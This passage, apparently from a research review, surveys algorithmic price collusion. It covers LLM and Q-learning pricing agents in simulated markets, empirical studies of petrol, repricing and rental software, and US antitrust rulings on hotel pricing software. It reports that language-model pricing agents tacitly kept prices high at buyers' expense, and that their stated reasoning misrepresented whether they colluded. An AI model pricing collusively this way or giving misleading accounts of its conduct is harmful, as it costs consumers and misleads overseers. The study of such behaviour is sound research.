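The researchers also paired a patient language model agent with a Q-learning agent that had already trained against another Q-learner. In 20 runs of 1,000 periods, the two never settled on a common price. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model agent's cooperative signals. A simpler possibility is that it could not coordinate with any new partner within 1,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents lost most of their profit gain whenever they met a new partner, even another Q-learner, and needed far more than 1,000 periods to recover it.

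### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers, and reported prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level for three, four and five sellers. But they measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the logit formula gives the correct one for each case.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price | Profit gain at that price |
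|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 91% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 57% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 36% |

Three sellers settled exactly on the monopoly price, but five sellers had not settled on a price after 1,000 periods. The five-seller figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price on offer at the end, so most of those sellers were charging more. Collusion gets harder beyond three sellers, as theory predicts, but prices in the five-seller market were still some way above the competitive level.

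In a smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, another model from 2025, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, and the price dropped to 2.00 when one of them was myopic. This drop brought the sellers closer to the monopoly profit, because 2.31 is far above the monopoly price. Two sellers that charge 2.31 earn only 0.239 each, barely more than under competition, while at 2.00 they earn 0.333. The researchers nonetheless count the drop as further evidence that differences between agents weaken collusion.

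These agents also responded strongly to direct instructions. When two patient agents were prompted to avoid collusion, without being told how, their average price fell to 1.04, just above cost.

### Markets that mix models from different companies

The smaller model in Keppo and colleagues' experiment came from the same family as the larger one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four companies: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods in the logit market. They received a shortened version of the profit prompt and a record of the last 20 periods. Lee ran 20 runs for each of eleven combinations: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no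 more than five of those periods.

| Market | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
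| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers left the market. Both buyers and sellers were worse off than under a monopoly. The sellers' negative profit gain therefore does not mean that they competed.

Most of the other results follow from the models' opening prices and when the models stopped adjusting them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and tended to settle higher. In four runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout.

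This looks more like inertia than deterrence. A seller that cuts to 1.50 while three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. When a rival newly undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. These figures include undercuts of a single cent, so sellers might have responded more often to deep cuts.

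The sellers that undercut their partners earned more. In the markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. That small difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage of about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. DeepSeek earned more than its partner in every pairing, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned least. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where the firm that keeps the price up loses sales to followers that charge slightly less.

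Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31 percent, compared with 40 percent for single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effects of particular pairings are also uncertain, because none passed Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The best-supported result is that the market with one seller using each model was less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, and expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones.

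### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that sellers using different language models can still keep prices high. Pairing a large and a small DeepSeek model made almost no difference in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, and Lee found no reliable effect of mixing models in general. However, the Q-learning agent in one study and GPT in the other could each keep the whole market from settling.

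Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms, but in Lee's experiment, replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of diversity. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, differences in goals, data and the type of algorithm lowered prices. Using a different language model may introduce none of these differences, and the new model may be more prone to charge high prices.

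The studies also seem to differ on which seller leads. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger DeepSeek model as the leader that anchored the high price, but in the run they show in detail, it ended at about 1.75 while the smaller model charged 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns 0.343 and the smaller one 0.300. As in Lee's markets, the seller with the slightly lower price earned more, regardless of which had led earlier.

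### What the agent sees

Firms can connect the same language model to their pricing in different ways. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two set-ups in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In one, similar to that of Fish and colleagues, the agent read the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period. In the other, which is much cheaper to run, the agent read only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods. It then assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices, and a simple program drew the actual prices using those probabilities.

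Collusion is hard in a market with identical products because the smallest price cut wins every customer. In tests of such a market, two agents with the full record still kept prices well above the competitive level, while two agents with summaries quickly moved their prices close to it.

To find what kept prices high, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market. Prices stayed high when the agent chose from a fixed list or assigned probabilities instead of naming a price. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's prices or replaced the full record with a summary. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but Keppo and colleagues also found that prices fell when they hid one seller's data.

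A firm might prefer the set-up with summaries because it can be profitable against other pricing algorithms. Agents with summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, including Exp3, by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The set-up that keeps prices high is easier to exploit. One learning algorithm used the rival's price to calculate what each alternative price would have earned. It priced just below such an agent and took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods.

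When one agent of each kind shared a market, the one with the full record often set a very high price and the other learned to charge somewhat less. Occasionally the high-priced agent cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost without ever settling. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest" and avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

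### What the agents write about their prices

Lee's data show that the written explanations of language model agents can be a misleading guide to whether they are colluding. Terms such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in 34 percent of DeepSeek's notes, 23 percent of Gemini's, 21 percent of Claude's and 0.1 percent of GPT's. Yet DeepSeek's markets were the least collusive of the three that settled, and GPT's had the highest prices of all. When four Gemini sellers were stuck at 3.00 and earning less than half the competitive profit, their notes described a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

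The text that agents write is still somewhat informative about their pricing. Planted sentences changed the prices GPT-4 set, and Bichler and colleagues found that agents given the full price record wrote mainly about their rivals, while agents given summaries wrote about which prices had been profitable. But Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that, across nine models, stated reasoning was an unreliable guide to collusive pricing.

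### Platforms and sellers that exploit shopping agents

Language models also choose products on behalf of buyers, and their choices have systematic biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, picked a product from the top half of the list 77 percent of the time. A platform can learn to profit from such biases through its rankings, and sellers through their product descriptions, without any contact between them.

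Affonso simulated one platform and six sellers of differing quality, all using Q-learning. The shopping agent was a formula with biases based on such measurements, not a language model. The platform chose how much weight to give sellers' payments for prominence, instead of quality, when ranking products, and the sellers chose how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Buyers' surplus was the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

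When only the platform learned, buyers' surplus fell by 27.0 percent. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent, because better sellers had higher margins and could invest more in their descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1 percent, more than the 17.4 percent loss from adding the two separate effects.

Whether the sellers' learning helped or hurt buyers depended on the platform's ranking rule. In tests with a fixed rule, the learning helped buyers slightly as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, but it cut their surplus by 69 percent when payments alone decided the ranking.

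Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the supply chain. It shares, at least in part, the two features that identify collusion in markets. Buyers are harmed, and sellers compete to pay the most for the top position instead of competing on quality, as buyers rely on them to do. But it is not collusion in Harrington's sense, because nobody rewards or punishes anybody, and each side gains from exploiting the shopping agent whatever the other does.

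## Evidence from real markets

In real markets, outsiders usually see only the prices, because firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use or when they installed it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe two other problems. Firms choose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect prices, such as better management. And even if the software raises prices, collusion may not be the reason. A program that forecasts demand better, or charges different customers different prices, can increase a firm's margin without weakening competition.

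### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues tried to overcome these problems by studying German petrol stations. Since 2013, the stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. The rule helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets stations see their rivals' price changes as they happen. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

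The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov describe four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reaction to competitors, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017. A new pricing manager could cause the same changes, but probably not at so many stations in the same few months.

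Because adopters differed from other stations, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brands often help their stations pay for new technology, and headquarters' decisions should not depend on conditions at any one station. The researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. This estimate would be biased if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

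An average increase isn't enough to identify its cause, so the researchers also compared markets with different numbers of stations and adopters. The table gives estimates from a working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), which used three markers. The intervals are calculated from its standard errors. The usual margin in a two-station market without adopters was 8.4 cents per litre.

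| Who adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The only station in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both of two stations | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Margins rose by 38 percent when both stations adopted the software and did not measurably change when only one did. If the software only forecast demand or wholesale costs better, a station would gain from it whether or not its rival adopted it. The published study has the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose by almost 40 percent when all of them adopted.

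The size of the effect is uncertain. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from a tenth to two thirds of the usual margin. In a 2020 version, which used prices for a different grade of petrol, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28 percent. The result for stations without a local rival does not rule out a gain as large as the 0.9 cents for adopters with competitors, since its interval includes that figure.

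Assad and colleagues interpret the delay of about a year as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. They argue that if the programs had only failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high from the start and then perhaps fallen. But a year is too short for the simulated learners discussed earlier. Stations whose behaviour changed went from about six price changes a day to nine, or roughly 3,300 a year, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed at least 400,000 periods. Commercial programs may learn faster because they start from historical data. Human cartels can also be slow. Assad and colleagues cite the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, which took several years to raise their prices. The delay therefore fits learning by the stations' managers about as well as learning by their software.

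### Did the stations punish price cuts?

When both stations had adopted, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes by cutting its own price rose by 18 percentage points, and by 23 points after a year. Stations did not become quicker to follow price increases. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about three days a month, but this undercutting disappeared after adoption.

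Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned from each other that a seller has little to gain from a price cut if its rival will follow within minutes. Such rapid matching could sustain high prices, but competitive sellers also answer price cuts with cuts of their own, as the best replies in the one-shot pricing game showed. The measure records whether the rival's price fell, not how far it fell or when it recovered, so it cannot show whether the programs followed the pattern that made the Q-learning results persuasive, in which a tiny cut set off a much larger one. Clark and Ershov call the behaviour only "somewhat analogous" to a trigger strategy, and also compare it to price matching.

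The researchers also used reaction speed as one of the markers of adoption, so their selection of adopters may account for part of the increase in quick responses. It would not explain why the increase was limited to price cuts.

Nobody outside the firms knows which software each station used, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Two stations that bought the same program may have let one supplier set both prices, without independent agents learning anything about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. Harrington (2024) proposes a statistical test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt. If they did, adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters, and otherwise it should not. But two independent programs that had learned to collude could also raise prices only when both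 were in use, so the German pattern alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

It also matters whether owners leave the software alone, and vendors say that most of their customers do. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that had learned to collude. Prices were higher at first with this option, but fell in later games as people kept overriding the algorithm or undercutting its prices. The experiment provided only limited evidence that such algorithms help collusion when people can choose whether to use them.

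### Simple rules and faster pricing

Many online sellers use much simpler tools called repricers, which apply a fixed rule to rivals' prices. A typical rule undercuts the cheapest competitor by a small amount, down to a floor the seller has chosen. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using repricers cut their own prices by 17 percent on average, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent.

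Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a product's price to get competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by an average of 11.4 percent. For a single product, that would almost exactly offset the earlier average fall, but the two estimates come from different events. The resulting price cycles resemble the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price, so prices could rise a good deal if resetting spread, but cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

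People designed these strategies to avoid price wars, so the higher prices are not autonomous collusion as the 2024 survey by Abada, Harrington and others defines it. In a University of Bologna thesis, Bramante used a purpose-built repricing program to test commercial repricers on an online marketplace. The commercial repricers were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under some market conditions.

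Differences in pricing speed can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found signs that the retailers had different pricing technologies. The published version, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

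The logit market from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose seller 1 can change its price only once a week, while seller 2 can respond immediately with its most profitable price. Seller 2 will answer a low price with a low price, so a cut wins seller 1 few customers. Seller 1 therefore does best by charging 1.64, and seller 2 then charges 1.54. They earn 0.237 and 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the competitive price. The average profit gain is 38 percent, although neither seller rewards or punishes the other and neither program has learned anything.

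Assad and colleagues rejected this explanation for the German results because a station's margin did not change when only its rival adopted algorithmic pricing. Their check rules out an effect of unequal speed. It is weaker evidence against Brown and MacKay's broader possibility that prices rise when both sellers commit to simple rules for responding to each other.

### Job advertisements and markups

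Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, looked for effects across many industries. They counted a firm as adopting AI pricing if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". According to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, such jobs grew from 0.12 percent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025.

Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) summarise the financial results in a bulletin for the Kansas City Fed. An increase of one percentage point in the share of a firm's pricing jobs that involve AI predicts 0.3 percent higher markups and over 1 percent higher sales. The measure is indirect. For example, the consultancy Deloitte advertised the most AI pricing jobs, and some of them presumably concern its clients' prices rather than its own.

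Adams and colleagues can explain these patterns without collusion, by modelling a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers' demand. The bulletin likewise attributes the gains to price discrimination. A test for collusion would have to compare firms whose rivals had adopted AI with firms whose rivals had not, as the petrol study did.

### Rents

Software that recommends rents offers more direct evidence of coordination. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) reports that landlords use a RealPage pricing algorithm for nearly a quarter of US rental units in multifamily buildings. RealPage has faced antitrust suits since 2022.

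*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses data on rents, occupancy and pricing software in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than comparable landlords without it and filled more flats. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, since coordination would have kept rents up. The recovery result is consistent with both coordination and a better response to the market.

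To separate the two, the researchers estimated how renters choose between buildings. They could then calculate the markup each landlord would charge under two models, one in which it maximised only its own profit and one in which all users of a program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives the cost implied by that model. If a model is correct, unexplained differences in its implied costs should be unrelated to outside factors that affect markups but not costs, so the researchers could use this test to compare the models.

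Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the joint-profit model fitted better among users of the same company's program, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. If independent programs had been learning to collude by watching the market, there would probably have been some coordination across the two groups. Its absence suggests that the cause was something users of the same program shared, such as its data or its method of recommending rents.

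Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the difference between the two markups at $25 per flat per month in 2019. Across the 4.2 million flats they believe use such software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, though they give about $1.5 billion. The estimate depends on their model of demand, and they had no access to the algorithms. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in the trade publication PYMNTS that fixed capacity can explain why the effect is so small. When most flats are full, a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants to rivals even without coordination, so coordination adds little to the markup.

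Pooled data might also change rents without collusion, because each landlord would know more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to measure that effect separately (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

### Simulated traders

Goldstein (2026) notes that the data for an empirical study of collusion between learning programs in financial markets are not readily available. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, therefore used simulations. Their reinforcement-learning speculators had private information about an asset and chose how aggressively to trade on it. Aggressive trading reveals the information through the price and reduces every speculator's profit, so the speculators earn more in total if they all trade less aggressively.

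The simulated trading agents learned to keep profits high in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the agents could infer from prices what the others were doing, and they used threats triggered by price movements. When there was a lot, such threats could not work, but profits stayed high because the agents had wrongly given up on aggressive trading after unlucky results. The simulations therefore reproduce both sides of the dispute about Q-learning sellers within one market. They also show a different kind of harm, because prices that reflect less information mislead everyone who relies on them. The simulations are not evidence that real trading programs collude.

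### Learned collusion or higher prices in general

Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial". That seems fair for pricing software in general, though the same software has also lowered prices, for example when Amazon sellers first adopted repricers and when landlords used it in a recession.

There is much less evidence for autonomous collusion, and almost all of it comes from the petrol study. Better forecasting does not easily explain the difference between one adopter and two, and the quick responses to price cuts are what a reward-punishment scheme would require. But a shared supplier or a pair of simple matching rules could produce both patterns. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the stations' software records, or an experiment in which some stations cut their prices at random times and researchers measured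 how far below those prices their rivals went and for how long.

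## Agreement and intent in competition law

Even if the German stations' software records became public and showed that two independent programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts, the owners would probably have broken no rule against collusion. To apply those rules, courts in both the United States and the European Union ask whether sellers agreed on a price, or at least coordinated it through some kind of contact, rather than how high the price is.

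### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains trade to some degree, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. Harrington explains that courts have also replaced the three nouns with the concept of agreement, a word that does not appear in the Act. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both an agreement and an unreasonable restraint.

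Courts judge most agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, which lawyers call the rule of reason. Price-fixing among competitors, however, is unlawful "per se", meaning that the court presumes harm and will not consider arguments that the price was fair. If the two sellers in the pricing example met and agreed to charge 1.60, they would be breaking the law even if the agreement later fell apart. But if they never communicated, and each kept its price at 1.92 because it expected the other to retaliate against a cut, they would have done nothing unlawful, even though their buyers would pay more than under the agreement.

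The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "unity of purpose" or a "meeting of minds" (in *American Tobacco*, 1946) and as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" (in *Monsanto*, 1984). The parties need not sign anything or even speak; a nod can be enough. Lawyers call this a tacit agreement, and it is unlawful. Tacit collusion, in which sellers only watch and respond to each other's prices, is lawful despite the similar name.

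Taken literally, "meeting of minds" would cover tacit collusion too. Harrington points out that a seller has reason to adopt a reward-punishment scheme only if it believes its rivals have adopted one, so collusion as economists define it also requires mutual understanding. But courts care how the sellers reached that understanding. According to Harrington, plaintiffs who win have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. When rivals behave alike only because each foresees the others' reactions, courts call this conscious parallelism and dismiss the case.

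Cartel members seldom leave a written record, so courts let plaintiffs build a case from parallel conduct together with "plus factors", further facts from which a court may infer an agreement. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the judges named three:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct against the defendant's own interests, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market
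- evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

The judges acknowledged that motive and conduct against self-interest prove little in a market with few sellers. Every such seller would like prices to stay high, and not cutting them is rational if rivals would notice and follow. The case therefore usually depends on evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

### Turner and Posner on interdependent pricing

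The classic defence of this rule is a 1962 article in the *Harvard Law Review* by Donald Turner, a lawyer and economist who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Turner granted that one could call interdependent pricing an agreement. But he thought that sellers in a concentrated market, like sellers everywhere, were only charging the most profitable price given how they expected others to behave. He also saw no workable remedy. A court would have to order each seller to ignore its rivals' likely reactions, and the only clear way to obey would be to price at marginal cost, which would turn judges into price regulators. If a few firms held lasting market power, Turner preferred to break them up.

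Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1969 that high prices do not follow automatically from having few sellers, because each seller still has to choose to hold back from competing. He compared the process to offer and acceptance in contract law. One seller makes an offer by raising its price in the hope that others will follow, and they accept by raising theirs. Since the sellers could choose otherwise, he reasoned, fines and damages could deter them as they deter an ordinary cartel, and courts would not need to supervise prices.

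Courts have sided with Turner. In a 1988 case about iron pipes, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote that interdependent pricing is lawful because a workable remedy is "close to impossible" to devise, not because the practice is desirable. Posner himself applied the same rule after becoming a judge. In a 2010 opinion on text-message prices, which Harrington quotes, he wrote that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" and forbids only agreeing or conspiring not to compete. Five years later he ruled for the phone companies in the same litigation.

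Learning algorithms weaken both arguments a little. Nobody can make a manager forget how a rival is likely to respond, but an engineer can remove past prices from a Q-learning program or set its discount factor to zero. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, agents without memory earned little more than competitive profits. At least some software could therefore follow the order that Turner considered impossible. Posner's case for deterrence assumes that somebody chose to collude, but a manager who installed a program to raise profits without knowing how it does so made no such choice. Fines might still persuade that manager to test the program first, but this supports holding firms to a standard of care, not calling their prices an agreement.

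### Messengers, hubs and machines that learn

Software can play very different parts in collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, distinguish four scenarios.

| Scenario | What people do | Evidence of agreement | Use of evidence about intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Agree on prices and have software carry out the agreement | Strong | Limited | Unlawful per se |
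| Hub and spoke | Let one algorithm determine prices for many competitors | Mixed | Clarifies the purpose and likely effect | Per se or rule of reason |
| Predictable agent | Each design a program that reacts to rivals in a predictable way | None | Shows motive and awareness | Possible, but under other laws |
| Autonomous machine | Each give a learning program a goal, such as profit | None | None available | Unclear |

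The messenger scenario is legally simple. In 2015 the Justice Department charged people who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace with fixing prices. They had agreed to coordinate their prices and then wrote code to do it. This was an ordinary cartel, and the sellers would have been just as guilty if the code had failed.

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, rivals make an agreement, called the rim, through a common partner, called the hub. A software vendor that recommends prices to competing hotels could be a hub. Each hotel's contract with the vendor is a spoke, and such contracts are often harmless. The per se rule applies only if the hotels have also agreed with each other.

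The "resetting" repricers that some Amazon sellers use come close to the predictable-agent scenario. Their designers meant them to get competitors to raise prices, but had no dealings with those competitors. Under Section 1, even an email in which a designer hopes for this result would not establish a violation, because hoping that a rival will follow is not the same as agreeing with that rival. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that US regulators might instead use the Federal Trade Commission Act, and that European regulators might use the rules on abuse of a dominant position.

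They call the autonomous machine the "trickiest" scenario. Harrington illustrates it with two competing booksellers whose managers each adopt a learning program without knowing that the other has too. The programs are too complex for either manager to predict. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits rise, and each manager separately decides to keep the program. Even if the managers found out about each other's software, it would not help them. Harrington concludes that this is collusion but not a violation of Section 1.

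A price alone is poor evidence of what anyone intended. Ezrachi and Stucke recall that pricing software once drove *The Making of a Fly*, a biology text, to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon, though no seller wanted that price or expected to sell at it.

The last two scenarios are hard to tell apart when the agents are language models. A merchant who tells an agent to maximise long-run profit has not designed any particular reaction to rivals, so the case looks like the autonomous machine. But if the merchant tries ten prompts and picks one because it keeps prices up across the market, the merchant has chosen a predictable agent, even though nobody wrote a rule for how it reacts to rivals.

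### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Most of the litigation has concerned hubs. Two US appeals courts ruled within a year of each other on lawsuits by hotel guests over the same family of pricing products, which forecast demand and recommend room rates. Rainmaker developed the products, and Cendyn, a hotel technology company, acquired Rainmaker in 2019.

The Ninth Circuit's August 2025 ruling in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (full text on FindLaw) concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests originally alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations, and that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The trial court dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first on appeal.

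That left the judges with separate contracts between each hotel and a vendor. They compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose advice may raise a hotel's profits without restraining competition for guests. They also imagined several hotels hiring the same market-research firm and learning that guests like to sleep late. All of them might start charging for a late check-out, but each would be as keen as before to win guests from the others. The licences did not stop any hotel from setting its own prices or using other software, so the judges affirmed the dismissal without applying the rule of reason. If each hotel had merely known that the others used the product, that would have been conscious parallelism.

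In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objects that the panel's opinion creates a new class of agreements exempt from the rule of reason, although experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

In the Third Circuit's case, guests pursued the claim that six casino-hotels in Atlantic City had agreed with each other. The judges reversed the trial court's dismissal on 29 July 2026.

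| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed through the vendor |
| Use of rivals' confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged, continuously and in real time |
| Acceptance of recommended prices | 90%, from the vendor's marketing | 90% |
| Alleged obstacles to overriding them | Staff need permission | Staff need permission, only for "extreme circumstances", and the vendor scores hotels on overrides |
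| Period over which hotels adopted the software | About ten years | Fourteen years |
| Result | Dismissal affirmed | Dismissal reversed |

According to the Atlantic City guests, each hotel's system continuously sent current room prices and occupancy to the vendor. The software combined them with the same confidential data from competitors and returned a recommended rate several times a day. The guests allege that every hotel knew this and knew that the others did too. They also point to a former Cendyn executive who publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and to vendor-led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

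To show parallel conduct, the guests point to the hotels' continuous use of the software and to market statistics. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them, though general inflation explains part of that rise.

The Third Circuit found all three plus factors in these allegations. The hotels had a motive, because they had struggled financially since the 2008 recession. They acted against their individual interests by not cutting their rates, since a casino-hotel with empty rooms loses gamblers as well as room revenue. They also exchanged confidential information, which is not unlawful in itself but can support an inference of price-fixing.

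The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels keeping rates high as rooms emptied. This seems too strong, because each hotel could decide on its own not to cut rates. If competitors can see a lower rate online and match it within hours, the hotel that cuts first gains few guests and everyone earns less. A page earlier in the same opinion, the judges describe this reasoning as ordinary in a market with few sellers. The alleged data sharing is much harder to explain as independent conduct, because a hotel would not normally want its rivals to benefit from its confidential booking data.

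The hotels argued that they could always reject a recommendation. The judges replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement, and that a 90 percent acceptance rate supports an inference that the hotels agreed. It also did not matter that the hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years, because the alleged conspiracy was in how they used it later.

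A research group that supported the hotels asked whether petrol stations would also break the law if they used the same pricing formulas in Excel. The judges thought this comparison left out the pooled data. They preferred a test that Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, proposed in 2017. She said that if "a guy named Bob" may not do something, an algorithm probably may not do it either. In her example, Bob collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tells them all what to charge.

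The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. At this stage judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether those allegations make an agreement plausible. The Third Circuit explicitly made no finding about how the software works and sent the case back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence that they may not find. Guests who sued over the same products in Las Vegas never alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

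Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) finds the rulings "largely reconcilable", and the text of *Gibson* supports that view. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels, and that hotels which agreed to follow non-binding recommendations would form a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. *Leaving Las Vegas* also counts the hotels' adherence to the recommendations as a difference between the cases, but that difference is small, since both groups of guests cited the 90 percent figure and mentioned override permissions. The claims that the hotels agreed with each other and pooled their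 data are much clearer differences.

Trial courts are also divided. A court in Seattle allowed a per se claim against users of Yardi's rental software to proceed in December 2024, while one in Illinois dismissed a case against the hotel-data company Amadeus in March 2026.

### Why separate learners fall outside both rulings

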